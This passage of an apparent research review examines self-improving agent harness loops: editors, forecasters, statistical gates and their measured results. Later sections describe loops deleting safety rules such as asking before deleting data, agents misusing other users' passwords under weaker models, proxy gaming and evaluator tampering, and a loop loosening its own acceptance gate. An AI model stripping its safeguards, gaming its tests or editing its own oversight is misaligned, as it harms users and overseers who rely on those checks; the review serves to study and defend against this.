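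The edits may still have been useful despite this result. The system asks for general improvements, and an edit that helps with every failure equally would show no special benefit for the one that prompted it. The choice of editor affected whether a new version worked at all. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing.

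In a second experiment, Rong He planted three bad rules in the instructions of a small model, Qwen3-4B. The same model then received one failed question with its correct answer, wrote a diagnosis and revised the instructions. A revision counted as neutralising a rule if it repaired at least half of the failures the rule caused.

| Planted rule | Effect on the agent | Result of showing the editor a failure |
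|---|---|---|
| Round arithmetic results to the nearest ten | Arithmetic accuracy fell from 80% to 27% | Neutralised in 5 of 6 cases where this rule caused the failure |
| Write counts in words | Counting accuracy fell from 90% to 0% | Neutralised in 0 of 12 cases where this rule caused the failure |
| Answer navigation questions with "Returns" or "Does not return" | None, because the agent ignored the rule | Removed in 1 of 28 revisions |

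No diagnosis identified a rule as wrong. For rounding, the editor usually decided that the agent had applied the rule when it wasn't needed, and limited the rule to questions that asked for rounding. For counting, the agent answered "five" when the correct answer was "5". In six of the 12 cases, the diagnosis was that the agent had failed to follow the rule, although the agent had followed it exactly. Two revisions then made the bad rule firmer.

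The navigation rule caused no failures, so the editor could not find it by tracing failures. All four revisions written without evidence of failure removed the rule, but they changed so much of the instructions that the score fell by 12.4 points on average. An inactive rule like this could still cause problems later, for example if a team switched to a model that followed it.

Repairing the failure that prompted an edit is also a poor predictor of whether the edit helps overall. When the instructions contained no planted rules, revisions corrected the agent's answer to the question shown to the editor 52% of the time and fixed its other failures 27% of the time. Yet the overall score fell by an average of 19 points, and only four of 27 revisions raised it. Many of the revisions had rewritten the line that kept answers short and in the required format. Allowing longer answers and grading their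 format less strictly recovered about half of the loss.

In a later study, the editor couldn't change that line, and revisions of the clean instructions lowered accuracy on held-out questions by no more than one point on average. The two studies differed in other ways, so locking the line may not account for all of the improvement. Both used small models, and a stronger editor might diagnose the counting rule correctly.

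### Repairs are easier to foresee than regressions

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AHE, the method that Wang, Zhu and colleagues later tested. In AHE, each edit comes with a prediction of which tasks it should fix and which it might break. After the next round, the system compares the prediction with the results and undoes edits that didn't work as predicted. Over ten rounds with GPT-5.4, the pass rate on the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks used in the search rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

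Lin, Liu and colleagues conclude that the loop's account of its own edits is "reliable for fixes but blind to regressions". HarnessX showed a similar weakness in its telecom collapse, which followed a run of accurate predictions.

Repairs are easier to guess than breakages, even by chance. At a 70% pass rate, an agent fails about 27 of the 89 tasks and passes 62. Suppose an edit fixes five of the failing tasks and breaks two of the passing ones. A failing task picked at random has a 19% chance of being one the edit fixes, while a passing task picked at random has a 3% chance of being one it breaks. The editor has also just read about the failures it is trying to fix, whereas the damage could appear in any passing task.

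Luck can make repairs look more predictable than they are. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time and happened to fail it twice in the last round. Without any edit, it has a 75% chance of passing at least one of its next two attempts. If it passes, a predicted repair would seem to have come true even if the edit did nothing. Luck also makes some passing tasks fail, and no editor can foresee those failures. Rerunning the unedited agent alongside the edited one would show how many predictions come true by chance.

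### Forecasting the result on every task

Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added a separate forecaster to HyperAgents, whose meta agent writes the edits. They call the forecaster an Improvement Dynamics Model (IDM). It is a program that calls a language model whose weights stay fixed, and it works as follows:

1. The meta agent drafts an edit.
2. The IDM reads the draft, the parent's results and the history of earlier edits. For each coding task, it estimates the chances that the new agent will solve the task, submit a wrong patch, submit an empty patch or fail to finish.
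3. The system turns these estimates into a predicted score and subtracts the IDM's average past error. If the result is below the parent's score, the meta agent sees the forecast and gets one chance to revise the draft.
4. The system tests the final edit, whatever the IDM predicts for it.

For example, suppose the IDM predicts a score of 40%, its past forecasts have been 10 points too high, and the parent scored 35%. The corrected forecast of 30% is below the parent's score, so the system sends the edit back for revision. The system never rejects an edit because of its forecast.

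Every five rounds, the meta agent also rewrites the IDM's code and instructions using its past errors. The new IDM replaces the old one only if it makes better forecasts over the next five rounds.

Xie and colleagues measure accuracy with the Brier loss,

$$\sum_c (p_c - o_c)^2,$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted chance of outcome $c$, and $o_c$ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and giving all four coding outcomes equal chances scores 0.75. In one example, an update improved the loss on later edits from 0.617 to 0.595, which is better than equal chances but far from perfect. New versions of the IDM beat the current version in 19 of 28 comparisons. A fair coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time.

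The forecasts use the content of the edit. Over 15 edits, showing the edit to the IDM reduced its loss by 16% on paper review and 20% on robotics, compared with showing it only the parent's code and past results. But the paper doesn't report how often the score fell when the IDM predicted it would, so the IDM's reliability as a warning of harm is unknown.

### Results in four domains

The main performance measure is the best score found so far, averaged over all rounds, which rewards finding good agents early. Over 40 rounds of coding, this average was 0.306 with the IDM, 46% higher than the 0.210 with HyperAgents. It was 5.9% higher on paper review, and robotics also improved. On mathematics grading, accuracy on held-out tasks was 4 points higher than with HyperAgents, and 8 points higher when the IDM had first developed on paper review and robotics. All these figures are medians over five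 runs.

The starting agent solved 16.3% of 166 held-out coding tasks. The median gain was 5.4 percentage points with HyperAgents and 13.3 with the IDM, for final scores of about 22% and 30%.

The IDM reached its score with more tokens, averaging 170 million per full coding run against 49 million for HyperAgents. When Xie and colleagues compared the two only up to the token count of a typical HyperAgents run, the IDM's advantage on the main measure fell from 46% to 10.9%. Some of the extra tokens went to testing. A new agent got the full test only if it first solved at least four of ten tasks, and more agents did so with the IDM.

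### The forecast or a second look?

Xie and colleagues also had the meta agent revise every draft once without a forecast, to test whether a second look alone would improve the edits.

| Method | Average success of new agents on ten tasks | Rounds that reached the full test |
|---|---|---|
| HyperAgents, no revision | 17.0% | 5.0% |
| Every draft revised, no forecast | 29.3% | 35.0% |
| Every draft revised, with forecast | 36.5% | 57.5% |
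| Only doubtful drafts revised, IDM never updated | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| Only doubtful drafts revised, IDM updated | 29.5% | 45.0% |

Revising every draft without a forecast raised average success by 12 points, and adding a forecast raised it by another 7. The main method, in the last row, achieved about the same average success as revising without a forecast, but used only 27 revisions in a typical run instead of 40.

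On the main measure, the updated IDM outperformed a second look alone by 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to 9.3. With equal token budgets, the advantage was 1.2 points, and the interval again included zero. It is therefore still uncertain whether the forecast itself helps.

Many drafts may need rechecking because they are broken. In one case, an edit left part of a prompt outside its quotation marks, which made the program invalid. The meta agent had detected the problem but reached its limit on tool calls before fixing it. The IDM predicted an 88% chance that each task would not finish, which triggered a revision that fixed the file. The repaired agent solved 11 tasks. An ordinary syntax check could have found the same error with almost no computation.

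Another draft edit would have done too little. It cleaned up one kind of formatting error in the text of research papers, and the IDM predicted that most papers wouldn't be affected. The meta agent then checked the saved papers, found leftover template text in some of them, and extended the edit to remove it.

### What a test has to show

Forecasts can't yet replace testing, so it matters how much evidence a test needs to provide. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which an edit is sure to improve an agent's average reward.

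Let $Z$ be the share of work that the current agent fails. A task that it solves 70% of the time counts 30% towards its failures and 70% towards its successes. Let $L$ be the amount that the edit adds to the overall average through the failures, and $D$ the average size of the change in reward on the successes, whether up or down. Then

$$\text{gain} \ge L - (1-Z)D.$$

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and an edit's effect on those tasks raises the overall reward by 6 points. If rewards on the other tasks change by an average of 5 points, the overall gain is at least $6 - 0.6 \times 5 = 3$ points. If they change by an average of 12 points, the lower bound is −1.2 points, which does not guarantee a gain. The edit might still help, because $D$ counts every change as a possible loss.

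Cai and colleagues turn this into a gate that accepts an edit only if the measured $L$ is large enough and the measured $D$ small enough to keep the bound positive after an allowance for measurement error. This keeps the chance of adopting an edit that doesn't help below a chosen limit. The guaranteed gains add up over a run if the error limits for all the decisions are small enough in total.

The guarantee assumes that the language model, the reward and the mix of users' tasks stay fixed, and that the test tasks come from the same mix. The gate also needs fresh measurements of the current agent after every accepted edit. The guarantee covers only the average reward, so an edit that causes a rare but serious failure could still pass.

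The gate also rejects every edit once an agent's success rate is high enough. Suppose an agent succeeds 96% of the time and the gate allows rewards on the successes to change by up to 5 points. That change could lower the score by $0.96 \times 5 = 4.8$ points, but fixing every failure would raise it by only 4, so the gate would reject even a perfect repair. A second version of the gate avoids this by measuring the edit's actual losses, but small gains still take many tests to confirm. Each time the gap to a perfect score halves, the minimum number of test runs needed in the worst case doubles.

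The theory describes how often a loop can expect to find a helpful edit, but it doesn't predict which edit will help. If each independent proposal has probability $P$ of meeting the chosen targets for $L$ and $D$, the chance that the loop adopts a proposal that meets them after $N$ proposals is at most $1-(1-P)^N$. With $P = 5\%$ and ten proposals, the chance is at most about 40%.

A loop can stall because it rarely proposes good edits or because its tests can't confirm them. To find the cause, Cai and colleagues generated 288 proposals on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming. About a third appeared to meet the targets of $L$ of at least 5 points and $D$ of at most 50 in repeated runs on separate tasks, but the gate accepted only two. Meeting those targets guaranteed an improvement only if the agent failed more than 90% of its tasks.

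At least one rejected edit was an improvement, though. In fresh runs, it raised the average reward on the separate tasks by at least 5.6 points, with 95% confidence. The gate had measured an $L$ of 14.6 points on its 48 validation tasks but rejected the edit because the true value could have been as low as 3.8, below the required 5.

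## What do the controls achieve together, and what do they miss?

Most experiments test one control at a time, but a working loop needs several. Their benefits don't simply add up, because two controls may stop the same bad edits, and a control can also block good ones.

### Lower cost at similar accuracy

Shah and Kathrotia compared a loop that had several controls with one that had almost none, using 60 Python bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Forty tasks came from the mathematics library SymPy and were split into 12 for development, 8 for validation and 20 held out. The other 20, all held out, came from the web framework Django. Every method started from the same 142-line harness, which gave the agent 12 turns per task. The agent ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a separate model, Gemini 4 Carbon, wrote the edits to the harness.

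The controlled loop edited one module at a time. Its gate checked that the new code ran, that validation accuracy didn't fall, and that the agent stayed under 110,000 tokens per task. The uncontrolled loop rewrote all four modules at once, with no validation and no token limit.

| Method | SymPy tasks solved, of 20 | Django tasks solved, of 20 | Tokens per task | Attempts used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
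| Starting harness | 2 | 0 | 114,800 | 0 |
| Starting harness, best of three attempts | 1 | 1 | 237,600 | 0 |
| Written rules only | 1 | 0 | 60,500 | 24 |
| Full rewrite without controls | 7 | 10 | 451,600 | 24 |
| One module at a time, with controls | 8 | 8 | 46,700 | 100 |

The controls didn't improve accuracy. The controlled harness solved 16 of the 40 held-out tasks and the full rewrite solved 17, but the controlled harness used about a tenth of the tokens. The full rewrite had raised the turn limit to 28 and left long outputs in the agent's context. The controlled loop also tried to raise the turn limit, to 18, but its gate rejected the edit because validation accuracy fell and the agent exceeded the token limit.

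When Shah and Kathrotia gave both harnesses to Gemini 4 Argon without further editing, the controlled one solved 15 tasks and the full rewrite solved 12. That difference could easily be luck. They report no repeated searches, so another search with either method might have produced a quite different harness. The comparison also can't show which control saved the tokens, because the loops differed in their modules, gate, token limit and number of attempts. The token limit is the most likely cause, since nothing pushed the full rewrite to use fewer tokens.

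Blocking empty or untested changes in code worked better than a written rule against them. In the loop limited to written rules, the first rule prohibited the agent from finishing with such a change. The agent still did so on 6 of 20 Django tasks, up from 3 with the starting harness. The controlled harness blocked these exits in code, and none occurred with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Better proposals

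Even a perfect gate can only choose among the proposals it receives. If none of ten proposals would help, it rejects all ten and the agent stays as it was.

Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026), in *Vestrum*, built a loop with controls on both the writing and the selection of edits. It adds instructions and checks to an existing harness, such as Claude Code, after studying between one and ten long tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4 Hard, it had seven development tasks and used these controls:

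- The **ceiling probe** gives the agent a complete procedure for each task and lets it try once. If it then passes checks it had always failed, better instructions can fix the failure. The loop proposed edits only for the five tasks where this happened.
- **Failure classes** describe each failure in terms that apply to other tasks, such as changing code before working out what has to stay true.
- The **generalisation filter** refuses edits that contain names, paths or facts from the development tasks.
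- **Scope** limits each edit to the kind of task it was written for.

The gate then accepts a set of edits only if the agent passes checks it had always failed, still passes the checks it used to pass on other kinds of task, and costs less than 1.5 times as much to run as Claude Code alone.

Parashar and colleagues removed parts of the loop and reran the search. The table shows how many checks on the development tasks changed from always failing to always passing, or the reverse.

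| Version of the loop | Checks gained | Checks lost | Cost relative to Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 16 | 1 | 1.32 |
| Without lessons from earlier rounds | 10 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Without the ceiling probe | 3 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Also without failure classes, filter and scope | 2 | 0 | 1.7 |

The biggest drop came from removing the ceiling probe, which helps the loop decide what to fix but rejects nothing. Also removing the filter, failure classes and scope lost only one more check but doubled the running cost. The first edit in that search also broke two checks on an unrelated task.

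Each variant had only one search, so luck could account for much of these differences. The filter is mainly meant to help edits work on new tasks, which a count of development checks can't measure, since an edit that copied an answer would also have raised the count. The researchers tested only the full loop's harness on new tasks. Over eight tasks with two attempts each, the share of checks passed rose from 63.7% to 70.3% at 3% higher cost.

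A rejection can also lead to a better proposal. In one search, the gate rejected an edit that gave the agent reference notes on every task, because a check on an unrelated task then failed. It accepted the same notes once the loop limited them to repair tasks.

### Varied code, similar ideas

A loop can stop exploring new ideas even though its edits still look varied. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied loops that edit the code for training language models, plus one that edits a prompt program for a fixed model, which is the task closest to harness editing. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the edits in the main runs, which lasted 300 rounds.

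The researchers found that the text of recent edits stayed as varied as before, but the number of distinct purposes behind them fell by about two-thirds. On the task of training a small model from scratch, 74% of the edits accepted by round 200 adjusted the optimiser or the learning rate. Many of these changes were tiny, such as increasing the warm-up from 200 steps to 220.

To find out whether the gains were real, He and colleagues used three separate measures:

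- The editor tries to raise the **in-loop score**, and the gate uses it to accept edits. In the prompt task, this was accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Easy.
- The **audit score** comes from different tests of a similar ability, here ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. An additional gate reads it every ten rounds, but the editor never sees it.
- The **blind score** comes from a further test, here OpenBookQA, which no part of the loop ever reads.

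The additional gate compares the gain in the audit score with the in-loop gain. If the gap is too large, the gate restores the last version whose gap was acceptable. There are also two controls on variety, one favouring neglected kinds of edit and one rejecting near-copies of earlier edits. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

| Loop | In-loop gain, relative to the ordinary loop | Audit gain as a share of in-loop gain | Blind gain as a share of in-loop gain | Fall in distinct purposes |
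|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 44% | 41% | 68% |
| Audit gate only | 0.95 | 67% | 62% | 55% |
| Variety controls only | 0.99 | 71% | 67% | 28% |
| All three controls | 0.98 | 79% | 74% | 21% |

The variety controls raised transfer without using the audit score, which suggests that the narrowing of ideas partly caused the poor transfer. Narrowing wasn't the only cause, because the audit gate also raised transfer while preventing little of it.

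The effects of the three controls partly overlap. Used alone, they raised the audit share by 14, 17 and 23 points. Used together, they brought it to 79%, whereas it would have reached 98% if their separate effects had added up.

Blind shares were 3 to 5 points below audit shares even in loops that never read the audit score. The gate therefore doesn't seem to have made the loops overfit to the audit tests, perhaps because it restored an earlier version only about three times per run.

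The ordinary loop's lead over random edits was much smaller on the audit tests than in-loop. The random baseline drew its edits from a fixed list that the model had written at the start. On the three tasks scored in percentage points, the ordinary loop gained an average of 10.0 points in-loop and the random one gained 4.9. Multiplying these gains by the audit shares gives audit gains of about 4.4 and 3.8 points, so a lead of 5.1 points in-loop became about 0.6 on the audit tests. With all three controls, the audit gain was about 7.7 points.

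Most tasks had only three runs per method, and three of the four tasks involved training a model. But the prompt task showed the same pattern, with the audit share rising from 49% to 82%.

### Good edits lost to a strict gate

Suppose a gate compares a candidate with the incumbent on 100 tasks, and the two versions get different results on about 15 of them. A greedy gate accepts about 45% of useless edits and 88% of edits that truly add 5 points. A paired coin-toss test at the 5% level accepts about 3% of the useless edits but only 28% of the 5-point improvements.

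The table shows what each gate would keep, on average, from 20 proposals if four were real improvements. The last row assumes that the gains add up and that useless edits do no harm.

| | Greedy gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Real 5-point gains kept, of 4 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Useless edits kept, of 16 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| Total true gain | 18 points | 6 points |

The strict gate loses most of the available improvement. But if only one of the 20 proposals helped and each of the other 19 lowered the score by 3 points when accepted, the greedy loop would end about 6 points down and the strict one about 1 point up. A loop therefore needs a strict gate if most of its proposals are harmful, and can use a looser one if they are good.

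*Masked Erosion* measured a similar trade-off with 40 tasks per decision. When an edit truly added 7.5 points, a paired gate at the 5% level accepted it only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for a greedy gate. Loosening the paired gate to the 20% level raised its acceptance rate to 54%, but it then also accepted 17% of edits that deleted a redundant safeguard.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a less costly form of strictness. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of harmful edits among those the loop keeps, instead of the chance of making any mistake. It builds on the betting test that ZayxShawn used in PACE, but the wealth a candidate needs changes from round to round. In round $t$, it is $1/\alpha_t$, where

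$$\alpha_t = \rho_t B_t (R_{t-1} + 1),$$

up to a fixed maximum. $B_t$ is the error budget that remains, $\rho_t$ is the fraction of it to spend this round, and $R_{t-1}$ is the number of edits accepted so far. For example, a 20-round loop with a 10% budget and equal spending starts with $\alpha_1 = 0.005$, so the first candidate needs a wealth of 200. If the gate accepts the first four edits, the fifth candidate needs only 40, because one mistake among five accepted edits is a smaller share than one out of one.

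Gao and colleagues tested TRUST with two models on two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark. On average, 2.78% of the edits TRUST accepted failed to help, compared with 45.59% for a greedy gate. TRUST also had the highest average final gain of the gates they compared, at 24.84 points. Its formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, because it covers only losses larger than a chosen tolerance and assumes a limit on how much reusing the validation tasks can inflate a score.

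### Which failures have tested controls?

The table shows the strongest evidence for each pairing of a failure and a control. "Loop" means someone tested the pairing in a loop that edits an agent, and "related" means someone tested it in a similar setting, such as a loop that edits a product. "Argued" means researchers recommend the control but haven't tested it. A dash means no evidence was found, though some may exist. The table also gives the result where a control clearly fell short.

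| Failure | Stricter gate | Fresh or hidden tests | Ablation | Locking parts of the loop | Provenance and rollback | Inspecting the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gain | Loop | Loop | Loop | – | – | – |
| Overfitting | Loop | Loop | Loop | Related | – | Loop |
| Proxy gaming | Related, failed | Loop | Loop | – | – | Related, mixed |
| Tampering | – | – | – | Related; loop, partial | Argued | Related |
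| Interference | Loop, mixed | – | Loop | – | – | Loop, one failure |
| Inherited defect | Loop | Related | – | – | Loop, partial | Loop |
| Safety drift | Loop, partial | Loop | Loop | Loop | Related | Loop |

The evidence is strongest for false gains and overfitting, where experiments on harness loops measured both the problem and the effect of a control. It is weakest for tampering. Atinafu and Cohen tested their locks only on agents that edited machine learning code, and the tampering auditors were tested on planted edits, not inside a running gate. The "loop, partial" mark comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine's hidden detector code.

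Some entries rest on limited evidence. Inspecting edits for overfitting has a "loop" mark because RRSI and Vestrum both use it, but neither measured its effect separately from their other controls. Hidden tests have a "loop" mark for proxy gaming because of AIDE², whose evidence comes from a single lineage.

### When the evaluator is wrong

No column in the table covers a faulty evaluator. Repeated runs reproduce the same wrong score, and held-out tasks don't help if the same faulty code grades them. Locking the evaluator preserves the fault. An evaluator bug let every proposal through the gate in one of Chen and Feng's runs.

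Such bugs may be common, because agent software is often poorly tested. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of open-source agent projects in which automated tests covered fewer than half the lines in the code that works with language models.

One way to find these faults is to give the evaluator edits whose effects are already known, as He and colleagues did to check their audit scores. Twelve edits from published training recipes kept an average of 93% of their in-loop gain on the audit tests, while eight edits designed to raise only the in-loop score kept 11%. A team could run a similar check regularly and stop the loop if the evaluator's scores no longer separated the two groups. The check would miss any fault that these edits don't trigger.

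### When the model changes

Some harm appears only after the loop has finished. *Masked Erosion* gave an agent notes containing other users' working passwords, and four overlapping rules against using them. With the loop's own model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either one of two of these rules was enough to prevent misuse, so deleting one caused almost no visible harm while the other remained.

In one loop, the gate checked every relevant task in its test batch for new misuse and still accepted three deletions in a row. With the final harness, DeepSeek misused passwords in 2.5% of runs, but the weaker Qwen3-30B did so in 57.5%. Two stronger models stayed at or below 5%. A company could therefore release an unsafe agent that had passed every check if it switched to a cheaper model without repeating its safety tests.

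A more sensitive gate can make this loss more likely. In a simulated operations service, researchers designed one safeguard, asking the owner before deleting anything, so that it lowered task success by about 15 points. All six loops kept the safeguard when a paired gate used 20 tasks per decision, but all six lost it when the gate used 40. The larger test correctly detected that removing the safeguard raised task success, but the gate measured nothing else.

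Most of these loops were designed to propose deletions, so the results don't show how often an ordinary loop would remove its safeguards. Locking the safety rules so that the loop can't edit them preserved the overlapping protection, as did testing each candidate with one safeguard removed at a time. But locking protects only text labelled as a safety rule. In three runs of the prompt-editing loop GEPA, every labelled rule remained unchanged, yet two of the final harnesses misused passwords when run with the weaker model.

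### When a loop can edit its own gate

Shah and Kathrotia propose as a design principle that an editable harness should never control its own permissions, grading or logs. They don't test a loop that breaks this principle.

The gate is a special case because ordinary task scores can't show whether a change to it is safe. Suppose an edit lowers the wealth threshold in PACE from 20 to 2. The agent still solves the same tasks, so a gate that only requires the score not to fall would accept the edit. The guaranteed limit on the chance of accepting a useless candidate would then rise from 5% to 50%. The damage would come from later edits, so the current test wouldn't reveal it.

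Testing a new gate requires a set of edits with known effects. The team could run the old and new gates on that set and compare how many good and bad edits each accepts. The loop must not be able to change the set or the comparison, so even a loop that improves its own gate needs some part it can't edit.
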